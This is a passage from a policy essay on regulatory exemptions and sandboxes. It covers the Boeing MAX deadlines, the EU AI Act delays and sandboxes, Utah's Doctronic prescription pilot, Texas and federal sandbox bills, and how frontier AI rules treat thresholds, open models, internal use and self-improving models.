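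This bargain was better than it may seem, because the original deadline applied only to aircraft the FAA had yet to certify, while the conditions also improve aircraft already carrying passengers. Its weakness is that the retrofit period starts when the FAA certifies the MAX 10, so every delay to that aircraft also delays safety equipment on all the others. Congress could have avoided this by adding a fixed deadline that would apply if it came first.

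The other case concerns a flaw in the MAX's engine anti-ice system. If pilots leave the system on for more than five minutes in dry air, part of the engine's housing can overheat and break away. In August 2023 the FAA ordered airlines to instruct pilots of MAX aircraft already in service to limit their use of the system. Boeing asked the agency to certify the MAX 7 with the same flaw and the same instruction, under an exemption that would last until the end of May 2026 while Boeing designed a repair. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The blowout was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but senators urged the FAA to refuse the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request later that month.

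The MAX 8 and MAX 9 kept flying with the flaw, even though much the same hazard was enough to keep the new MAX 7 out of service. Airlines already depended on the MAX 8 and MAX 9, so grounding them would have cancelled thousands of flights, while refusing to certify the MAX 7 would cancel none.

### The EU's postponement

The Digital Omnibus gave a whole class of companies temporary relief without requiring them to apply for it. It moved the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it delayed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready and because it feared compliance costs would rise too far under the original timetable.

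The main objection to the delay is that people who apply for jobs or loans go without the Act's protection for another 16 months because public bodies and standards organisations missed their deadlines. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about the delay and suggested keeping the original date for some duties. Companies that had prepared on time could also complain that the postponement rewarded those that had not.

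The treatment of existing products strengthens the first objection. They are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Under recital 39, a provider that has lawfully put even one unit on the EU market before the new date can keep selling identical units after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the others have no deadline. Providers therefore have a reason to delay large improvements, possibly including safety improvements. Competition should limit the problem, since few customers will want software that has barely changed in years.

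The European Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other guidance existed, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council kept these two dates but dropped the link to standards and guidance.

The rejected design could therefore only have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for recruitment software would have begun in August instead of December. But companies would have had only six months' notice of the date, and the Commission would have been judging the results of its own preparations. The fixed dates seem the better choice, since the rejected design would have gained only a few months. A trigger with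 no final date would have been much worse, because many of the experts who write European standards work for companies that the standards will affect.

The fixed dates don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. According to the recitals, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time, but the Omnibus provides no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards are late, companies would have to comply without them or ask for another postponement, and they know from the first one that such requests can succeed.

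### Rules that wait for the tools to comply with them

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes another kind of starting event, an *automatability trigger*, which would delay a rule until AI tools can do the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of this work, such as running evaluations, monitoring for incidents and drafting reports. The usual alternative, a threshold based on computing power or spending, puts the cost on companies that can afford it, whereas a trigger is meant to cap the cost for everyone.

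One example is a hypothetical law that would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that make a novice at least 50 per cent more likely to engineer a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the testing for this ability, and small companies may struggle to afford it. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that there was an automated test that had false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent, cost no more than $10,000 per model, was available to every company on fair terms, and produced a summary that people could check.

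Those error rates would be good enough in practice. If the tool tested 1,000 models, five of them dangerous, it would probably catch all five and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones. Experts could easily review 15 models by hand.

Showing that the tool was that accurate would be much harder. By the same arithmetic as for Tarnbrook's tests, officials would need to try it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that it overlooks no more than one in a hundred. If 300 models could already help a novice make a pathogen, the law would be far too late. Officials could instead create variants of a few dangerous models, but these would resemble each other and so provide less evidence than 300 separate ones.

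The example also depends on one official, because the law never takes effect unless the Secretary makes the determination, however dangerous models become. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that models could gain dangerous abilities before the tools exist, and that the real savings from automation are hard to measure. They also point out that a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training target, rewarding a model for getting better at designing pathogens.

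The proposal gives some companies a reason to build compliance tools, because a law that takes effect only when such tools exist would bring them customers. But frontier developers may be best placed to build the tools, and doing so would bring into force a law that binds them. Some duties can't be automated in any case. O'Keefe and Frazier name physical security, some testing by humans and any required waiting period, such as a 90-day ban on using a new model.

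A price trigger looks more useful for ending an exemption than for starting a rule. Legislators could apply a testing requirement to the largest developers immediately and exempt smaller ones until an approved tool cost less than $10,000 per model or until a fixed date, whichever came first. Small developers would avoid testing costs they can't yet afford, and an official who was slow to approve a tool couldn't delay the rule for the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. A small developer whose model already showed dangerous abilities would need to lose the exemption at once.

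### When customers depend on the product

People can become attached to an AI model quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users complained. No regulator was involved, and most of those users could have managed with the new model. A regulator that wanted to remove a model from hospitals would face stronger resistance, and the hospitals would have better reasons to object.

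Suppose Tarnbrook gets a one-year exemption to supply 40 hospitals with a model that reads scans, before an evaluator has finished its report. Late in the year, the regulator learns that the model causes two serious errors a week and that a safe replacement is ten weeks away. Leaving the model in use until then would cause about 20 more errors. Switching it off overnight would cause delays that lead to 50 errors, because the hospitals have cancelled their old software and moved staff to other work. The regulator would be right to leave the model in use, even though it is dangerous. If the hospitals had kept their old system ready and the switch led to only five errors, the regulator would be right to withdraw the model at once.

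Dependence also makes an exemption politically harder to end. The hospitals would join Tarnbrook in asking for more time, and the officials who granted the exemption would have to admit that it had gone wrong. Both pressures grow the longer the exemption lasts, which is a good argument for short terms. However, a term that is too short yields little evidence and may deter the careful customers a regulator most wants in a trial.

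Late decisions make these pressures worse, because refusal causes the most disruption just before a deadline. The EPA ruled on most of the 2025 petitions a day before refineries had to comply. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, and Congress voted on the MAX four days before its deadline. A law could require the holder of a one-year exemption to apply for renewal six months before it expires, and the regulator to answer three months before expiry. If the regulator didn't answer, the exemption would lapse on its original date. In the United States, Congress would have to state this expressly, because the general rule is that a licence stays in force while a renewal request is pending.

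Under automatic lapse, a useful exemption could end just because the regulator is short of staff. One way to reduce this risk is to allow a single extension of perhaps 30 days, during which the holder may serve existing customers but not take on new ones. A longer extension would bring back the problem that automatic lapse is meant to solve.

Renewal should also require evidence that didn't exist when the regulator first granted the exemption. Tarnbrook would have to report how the current version of its model had performed in the 40 hospitals, and the evaluator would have to check the figures. The refineries' record suggests that renewal should also depend on progress toward compliance. If a company asks for a third renewal and is no closer to complying, either it isn't trying or the rule is wrong. If the rule is wrong, the legislature should change it for everyone.

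The hospital example also shows why the holder should file a *wind-down plan* before it signs up its first customer. The plan would name a fallback for each hospital and say who pays to keep it working, how much notice customers get, how they recover their data, and which uses must stop first. US law on emergency medicines already contains some similar provisions. The health secretary must announce the end of an emergency declaration far enough ahead for suppliers to deal with leftover stock, and patients already taking a product may continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

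A written plan may not work, though. Large American banks must file plans for their own orderly failure, and in 2016 regulators found that the plans of five of the eight largest were not credible. An AI regulator should therefore require rehearsals, such as running each hospital on its fallback for one day every three months. This would be expensive for developers and inconvenient for hospitals, but a hospital that can't manage for a day without the model depends too heavily on a product whose exemption is temporary.

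No plan of this kind works for an open-weight model, so a regulator that lets a company publish a model's weights under an exemption should assume the effects will outlast any end date.

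## AI sandboxes and waiver programmes in operation

Several governments already run programmes that combine these conditions. A regulator admits a few firms, limits what each may do and for how long, and collects reports. Most are regulatory sandboxes, but they offer firms very different benefits. Utah waives rules for a company by contract, while a company in an EU sandbox must still obey the AI Act and gains mainly protection from fines.

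### The British financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and admitted its first firms in November 2016. Ellis reports in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that the FCA accepted 24 of 69 applicants, including the banks HSBC and Lloyds.

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm proposes a test and explains how its product is new and would benefit consumers. FCA staff help the firm improve its plan, and the firm is admitted only once both agree on it. A case officer then helps the firm with its authorisation and safeguards. In the early rounds, firms tested their products on a limited number of customers for six months, reported the results and left, and many applied for permanent authorisation when they did.

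The FCA's sandbox relaxes few legal requirements. According to its *Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm that carries out a regulated activity still needs authorisation, though this is restricted to the agreed test. The FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is too burdensome for the test, but it can't waive national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is enough, the FCA can write a letter promising not to take enforcement action. The letter expires when the test ends and doesn't limit the firm's liability to customers it harms.

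The best-known evidence on the sandbox comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which uses data on the capital that British financial technology firms raised between early 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups by then, so researchers could compare the capital raised in 2017 by a firm that entered in November 2016 with that raised by one that entered in July 2018. The FCA accepted both firms, so a difference between them is less likely to come from one being a better company.

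Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than firms that entered later, a difference of roughly $700,000. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same figure. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entry increased a firm's chance of raising any capital by 50 per cent, and that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

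The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when most tests had barely finished. Investors therefore seem to have responded more to the FCA's decision to admit a firm than to the test results. Small and young firms, which investors find hardest to judge, gained the most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed less advice from a case officer.

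None of this shows that the sandbox made products safer. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that too little time had passed to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. A firm that sold a harmful product at a profit would count as a success in their data. The FCA also chose which firms to admit, and matching them with outside firms by age, industry and location can't fully correct for what its staff saw in the applications. A study of safety would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

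The early jump in funding is also slightly worrying for AI. If investors treat admission as an endorsement, patients and employers may do the same before the regulator has learned anything from the test.

### How an EU sandbox works

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. A state can share one with its neighbours if its firms get equivalent access. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox. The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which sets common rules for all of these sandboxes, on 10 November 2026.

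To join a sandbox, a start-up whose software ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, would have to apply before putting the software on the market. A product already on sale qualifies only if it undergoes substantial changes, according to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the regulation. Under the recitals, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, the authority chooses projects by considering the legal difficulty they raise, how much regulators could learn from them, the public benefit, and how novel and mature the proposals are. A new safety measure can count as novelty, which is a good idea because it gives firms a reason to bring safety work into the sandbox. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs. A rejected applicant can appeal.

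The start-up and the authority then agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the objectives, methods, conditions and timetable. The Omnibus added that the plan must ensure appropriate safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft that preceded the adopted text, required the plan to include an end date and a list of the legal duties under examination. An incident reporting procedure was required only where the likely risks made one necessary. This condition seems too lenient, since such a procedure is most useful for incidents nobody thought likely.

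During the test, the authority advises the start-up on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The data protection authority also takes part, because the software processes applicants' personal data. If a significant risk appears, the start-up must reduce it. If it can't, the authority may suspend the test or end the start-up's participation, and must inform the AI Office. The Commission's draft also let authorities suspend a project for breaching the plan.

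At the end, the start-up can get written proof of what it did and an exit report on the results. The software still needs a conformity assessment, but the assessors must take both documents "positively into account" to speed it up. The exit report becomes public only if the start-up and the authority both agree, so a firm whose test went badly can keep the full report private. Under the draft, an authority could publish the main non-confidential findings without the firm's consent. The Act requires authorities to publish annual reports, or extracts from them, that cover incidents and lessons learned.

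The relief on offer is quite specific:

| Matter | What the sandbox relaxes | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | No administrative fines under the AI Act if the firm keeps to its plan and follows guidance in good faith; the same goes for other laws if their supervisors took part and gave guidance | The duties themselves, and the authority's power to order corrections |
| Personal data | Under Article 59, a firm may reuse lawfully collected data to develop certain systems in the public interest, such as health or public safety | Strict limits on access, sharing and storage, and the rest of data protection law |
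| Tests on real people | The firm may test a high-risk system before its conformity assessment | The Act's bans, and other laws on such tests |
| Damage to others | Nothing | Full liability under EU and national law |
| Sale after the test | The assessment may go faster | Every requirement for putting the system on the market |

An EU sandbox resembles a no-action letter more than a waiver. The rule still applies, but the firm will not be fined for breaking it by accident. Victims can still sue, which gives the firm a reason to be careful even while the regulator is lenient. This reason is weaker for a start-up with little money, which may be unable to pay for serious damage. The authority could address this by making insurance a condition of the sandbox plan.

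### Tests on real people

The AI Act lets firms test AI systems in real-world conditions inside a sandbox or, under Article 60, outside one. Outside a sandbox, the provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. The Omnibus extended the scope for real-world testing, and its new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

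People who take part must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the provider to delete their data. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people concerned. In every test, it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

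These conditions protect outsiders more than securities disclosure does, because the people at risk get a say as well as the customer who buys the software. But they are hard to meet in recruitment. A job applicant may agree to the software because she fears that refusing will count against her. And if the software rejects her and somebody else gets the job, the decision is hard to undo. The start-up could avoid both problems by letting human recruiters make every decision and comparing the software's rankings with theirs afterwards.

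Consent also works only for people the provider can identify, such as a hospital's patients, and not for the future victims of a model that helps criminals write malware.

### What the EU sandboxes have achieved so far

The AI Act's sandboxes have little track record yet. Spain started first, with a pilot of 12 high-risk systems. This experience helped the Spanish authority publish guidelines on complying with the Act in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The number of national AI sandboxes operating today depends on the definition, because data protection authorities in several countries have run their own under older laws. Member states may share a sandbox, so the Act does not guarantee 27 separate ones in August 2027. Sandboxes that opened before November 2026 started without the common rules.

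The protection from fines is less valuable at first because the high-risk duties for recruitment software begin on 2 December 2027, and a provider can't be fined for breaching them before then. The Commission's draft gave authorities three months to choose among applicants. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took the full three months, the first firms would hear back one month before the duties began. Most early participants will probably get advice on future rules but little relief from current ones.

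*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names three challenges in its full title: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers.

Capacity is a problem for AI sandboxes because a few officials may have to understand hiring software one month and medical scanners the next. Authorities in different countries also need to coordinate, because they could interpret the same duty differently, which would give firms a reason to apply wherever the advice is most lenient. Attracting firms may be harder than either, since joining is voluntary and a firm that joins shows its weaknesses to officials who may later have to police it.

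Supporters hope that sandboxes will improve the rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes of every kind, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The member states agreed on the recommendation on 4 December. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, sandboxes under the recommendation can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. They should also have clear terms on liability, an exit strategy, and procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. This is more ambitious than the AI Act's sandboxes, which leave the duties in force, but only legislation, not a recommendation, can give a regulator the power to waive a rule.

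### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah goes further than the EU. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign *regulatory mitigation agreements*, contracts that temporarily relax state rules for one company. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, an agreement can cover restitution to users, time to correct a breach, civil fines, and other terms that suit the technology. The office signed its first two agreements with ElizaChat, whose app offers teenagers mental health support through their schools, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

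The third, signed in January 2026, has attracted the most controversy. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed practitioner. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the medicine for certain chronic conditions. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

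The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon after the system has issued the prescription. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. A clean record can justify relaxing limits in steps like these, though Utah does so by reducing supervision instead of raising the number of users.

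The other terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

- The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice.
- Doctronic reports every month on how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It also submits a random selection of cases.
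- It must report any harm to a patient that it learns of, and deliver a final report within 30 days of the end.
- Before the system deals with a request, the patient must learn that it is AI, how Doctronic will use the data, and where to complain.
- Doctronic can't sell patients' data or mention the agreement in advertising without permission.
- Anyone harmed can still sue, and all federal law still applies.

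The advertising rule sensibly addresses the risk that people will mistake admission for approval. The harm-reporting rule is weaker because Doctronic has to report only the harms it knows about. A patient who reacts badly to a medicine will probably see her own doctor, who may never tell Doctronic. The state could find more of these cases by contacting a sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals.

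If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement becomes void and the state's licensing division can take ordinary action against the company. Without the agreement, the default rule would require Doctronic to stop automating renewals or put a licensed practitioner in charge of them.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and asking for its immediate suspension. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that check, a patient can stay on a poor treatment for years.

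The state refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system must carry out the checks the board described, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The board seems right that the state should have consulted it earlier, since doing so would have taken little effort. Its case for suspension was weaker while physicians saw every prescription before it reached the pharmacy, but the state can't give the same answer once the second phase begins.

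In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered another condition, access to the patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is a fair standard for one patient, who might otherwise get a hurried renewal or none. It is less suitable for the whole programme, because a software flaw can affect every patient with the same medical condition, while a doctor's mistake usually affects one.

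The first results came out the same month. Over five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so Utah has begun an independent review.

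At those rates, out of 1,000 requests the system would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65. In the first phase they can stop all 65. In the third phase, if they checked one renewal in ten, about 58 of them would reach patients without a physician seeing them. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, for instance where a physician wanted a blood test first. The state has each one scored for risk, and those scores matter more than the overall percentage. It would also help to know how often two physicians working separately agree. The system is doing well if they agree in 92 per cent of cases, but it isn't ready to work alone if they agree in 99 per cent.

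Doctronic's twelve-month pilot in Utah began in January 2026 and is nearly over. The state may extend it, since the programme allows terms of one to three years. A good renewal decision would rely on the independent review rather than Doctronic's own figures.

### Texas and the federal bill

Texas created a sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

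| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an official may waive | State rules named in the agreement | State licences, registrations and other rules that stand in the way of a test | Federal agencies' rules |
| What stays in force | Federal law, other state law and victims' right to sue | The Act's core bans, federal law and any state law not waived | State law, and consumers' claims for harm |
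| Who decides | Office of AI Policy, with the agency concerned | Department of Information Resources, with the agency concerned | White House science office, after the agency's review |
| Longest term | One to three years | 36 months, or longer for good cause | Two years, renewable four times |
| Reports | Monthly in the Doctronic pilot | Every quarter, on performance, risks and feedback | Incidents within 72 hours, plus regular reports |
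| Status | At least three agreements, with early results from one | In force, apparently without published results | Not law |

A Texas applicant must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will deal with harm. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish a participant for breaking a rule the sandbox has waived. The state's AI council or the agency concerned can recommend that the department remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public. The law's most useful feature is its list of bans that the sandbox can't lift, because it prevents officials from waiving the most important rules. The bans cover, for example, AI systems designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime.

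Texas may also offer less relief than the length of its programme's term suggests. Its AI law places few duties on private companies beyond those bans. Most of the relief will have to come from waiving older licensing rules in fields such as medicine or finance, so a company that needs no licence has little reason to apply.

The SANDBOX Act would cover much more. A company could ask for relief from almost any federal agency's rule that hinders its AI product, if it described the risks and how it would reduce them. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with a possible extension. If the agency didn't answer in time, the science office would presume it had no objection. Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI keep useful products off the market. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that the bill would make safety rules optional for AI companies.

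Approval by silence is a poor way to fix old rules, though Cruz has a point that some need fixing, such as the vehicle standards that assume a human driver. If an agency received 60 applications and could properly examine only 20 in the time allowed, the other 40 could be approved without anyone having studied them. In 2024, the EPA stopped letting companies start making low-volume chemicals on the basis of its silence. The waivers could also last ten years in total, which is very long for an experiment and would give customers plenty of time to become dependent on the product. However, the bill would require the science office to report to Congress on which rules to amend or repeal, which could turn individual waivers into proper reform.

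### Britain's newer programmes

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called AI Airlock. Companies and officials work together on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as how to monitor a system that changes after approval, but the companies remain subject to device law. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and covered seven case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*. The report includes lessons from an independent evaluation and recommends changes to the regulation of medical AI, but it isn't formal guidance.

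Because AI Airlock waives no rules, it exposes patients to little extra risk, and the agency can learn from a company without promising it anything. But the agency can't use it to learn what would happen if a rule were relaxed. A regulator that suspects a rule is unnecessary eventually has to let someone operate without it, as Utah has done.

In October 2025 the British government published a plan for an *AI Growth Lab* that could operate across the economy, and asked for evidence until early January 2026. Ministers or regulators would temporarily modify particular rules for supervised tests, and could make the change permanent if a test succeeded. The government named areas it would protect from such changes, including consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. The lab still appears to be a proposal, and changing rules that Parliament has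 written would need Parliament's authority.

The protected areas are reassuring but will be difficult for officials to apply. Many rules that slow down an AI product exist partly for safety, including the requirement that a physician renew a prescription. If the government reads "safety" broadly, the lab will have almost nothing to waive, but a narrow reading would protect little. The law would need to say who decides how to read the word, preferably someone outside the department that promotes AI.

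### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

None of these programmes appears to have admitted a frontier developer's new model for testing or waived a rule meant to prevent catastrophe. Some participants may build their products on a frontier model, but the relief applies to the product, such as a prescription service, not to the training or release of the underlying model.

Sandboxes probably have little to offer frontier AI developers. They help companies, often small ones, with licensing and product rules that were written for people or older machines. Frontier developers are large, and most of the catastrophic-risk rules that bind them are new and require them to publish and report information, so they can release their models without a sandbox.

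The AI Office may open the EU's planned central sandbox to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include a frontier developer's assistant. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a participant who follows the sandbox plan in good faith will pay no fines "for infringements of this Regulation". The developer might argue that this exemption also covers its separate duties on the underlying model, including those on systemic risk. That reading seems unlikely, because the sandbox is for AI systems and the safety duties concern models, but the Commission could easily rule it out in the plan.

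The SANDBOX Act could matter more if Congress revived it. Federal agencies today have almost no binding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models to waive. If Congress later told an agency to write some, a developer could ask for a waiver unless the new law excluded this. If the agency didn't respond, that would count in the developer's favour.

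## Exemptions within rules for frontier AI models

Frontier developers seldom apply for exemptions, because the rules for their models already exclude many developers, models and uses. Legislators wrote most of these exclusions for start-ups, universities and open-source programmers, though large developers can use some of them. A newer proposal would exempt safety research from a waiting period, and only frontier developers would need that exemption.

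### Developers below the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under it by training in stages. The law's $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties also includes affiliates' revenue. New York's legislature first used a different measure in the RAISE Act, $100 million of spending on computing power, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced it with California's revenue test.

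These thresholds spare companies that could hardly afford the paperwork, and a developer can tell in advance whether the law will cover it.

The main objection is that both measures can miss a dangerous model. Engineers commonly estimate training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses per token (a piece of text) and by the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, yet its developer reported results close to those of the leading closed models at the time.

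Revenue is a worse guide to danger, because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Under SB 53, such a company would have only the lighter duties, no matter how capable its model was.

In its policy framework, Anthropic proposes to cover models whose capabilities could pose catastrophic risks, and to use revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Covering models by capability targets the danger itself, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Legislators could combine capability and compute thresholds by requiring developers to test any model trained with more than a fairly low number of operations, and using the results to decide whether the heavier duties apply. SB 53 has a way to correct its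 thresholds, since California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Research and in-house use

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Act still covers tests in real-world conditions. The exclusion lets universities and companies experiment freely, on the assumption that a model in a laboratory can't hurt the public.

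That assumption is doubtful for a frontier developer, whose own staff may be a new model's heaviest users. One of the Act's recitals would also excuse a developer from the duties on models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a company never sold its best model but used it to write most of the code for the next one, it could call this an internal process. The AI Office could reply that the model is essential to a product, because the next model would not exist without it. The recital doesn't settle the question, though a developer that signs the code of practice agrees to assess systemic risks before release.

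*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how American and European rules treated internally deployed models in 2025. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Some rules rely on an assessment at a single moment, while a company may change an internal model every week. Regulators also know much less than the company, and may not know that a system exists.

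SB 53 deals with internal use better than most laws, since large developers' frameworks and risk summaries must cover it. But developers must publish a report on a new model only when they offer it to others, and California largely has to trust the summaries. Amodei's proposed law would apply earlier, requiring a risk assessment each time a frontier model begins training or internal use, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary of Amodei's essay.

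A large developer trains many experimental models, and fully assessing each one would make it easy to overlook the few that matter. It would make more sense to base the assessment requirement on what a model is allowed to do. A model that can change the company's code, spend its money or start training runs needs an assessment even if no customer ever uses it, while a small test model that only answers its developers' questions probably doesn't.

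### Open models in Europe and the United States

The AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if the provider charges for it, or if its licence forbids commercial use or excludes companies with very many users. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content.

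The reasoning is that publication already gives outsiders much of what the documents would contain, and that many open-source developers have no compliance staff. The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

This is a sensible place to end the exemption, but ending it there does little good if the provider discovers the risk only after publishing the model, when copies are already circulating. The Act makes an earlier assessment possible because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this well before training ends.

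By contrast, the White House framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves open-weight models out of its early testing, whatever their capabilities. The exclusion fits the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to publish open models. An American testing scheme would also have little power over those companies' Chinese competitors.

The exclusion is backwards as a safety measure, because an open model can't be withdrawn after release and so needs testing beforehand more than a closed one does. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a defender of the framework could argue that government evaluators will already have tested something more capable. But they will have tested it with its owner's filters and account checks, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without such safeguards. Excluding only those open models below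 a certain level of capability would protect small developers nearly as well.

### Updates that add little risk

Developers often release small updates, and a full safety assessment of each would be expensive and teach them little. The EU code of practice therefore lightens some duties, including the duty to bring in external evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally be one that has been through the full assessment or was already on the market before the code, and the developer must know it well. For each kind of systemic risk, the developer then has to conclude that:

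- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- no known difference between the two models is likely to increase the risk

This is an equal safety test, but it is more practical than one a regulator could apply to a wholly new model, because the developer can run the same tests on both models and compare the results without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

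However, a benchmark cannot measure improvement beyond its maximum score. If the reference model already scores 98 per cent on a test of dangerous biology, a far more capable successor can hardly score higher and may look equally safe. The developer also makes the comparison itself, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have caught a mistake. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having outside evaluators repeat the comparison for a random sample of exempted updates.

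### The waiting period and its exception

Unlike any of these exclusions, Amodei's speed limit was designed for a model that helps to build its successor. Such help covers "a broad spectrum of activities", according to the essay as quoted by Häggström. They range from writing code that filters data, which companies have used models to do for years, to building a successor with no human involved, which a future model might do. The essay proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two.

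The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. There would be a narrow exception for safety work. The law would also exclude companies that are not at or near the frontier.

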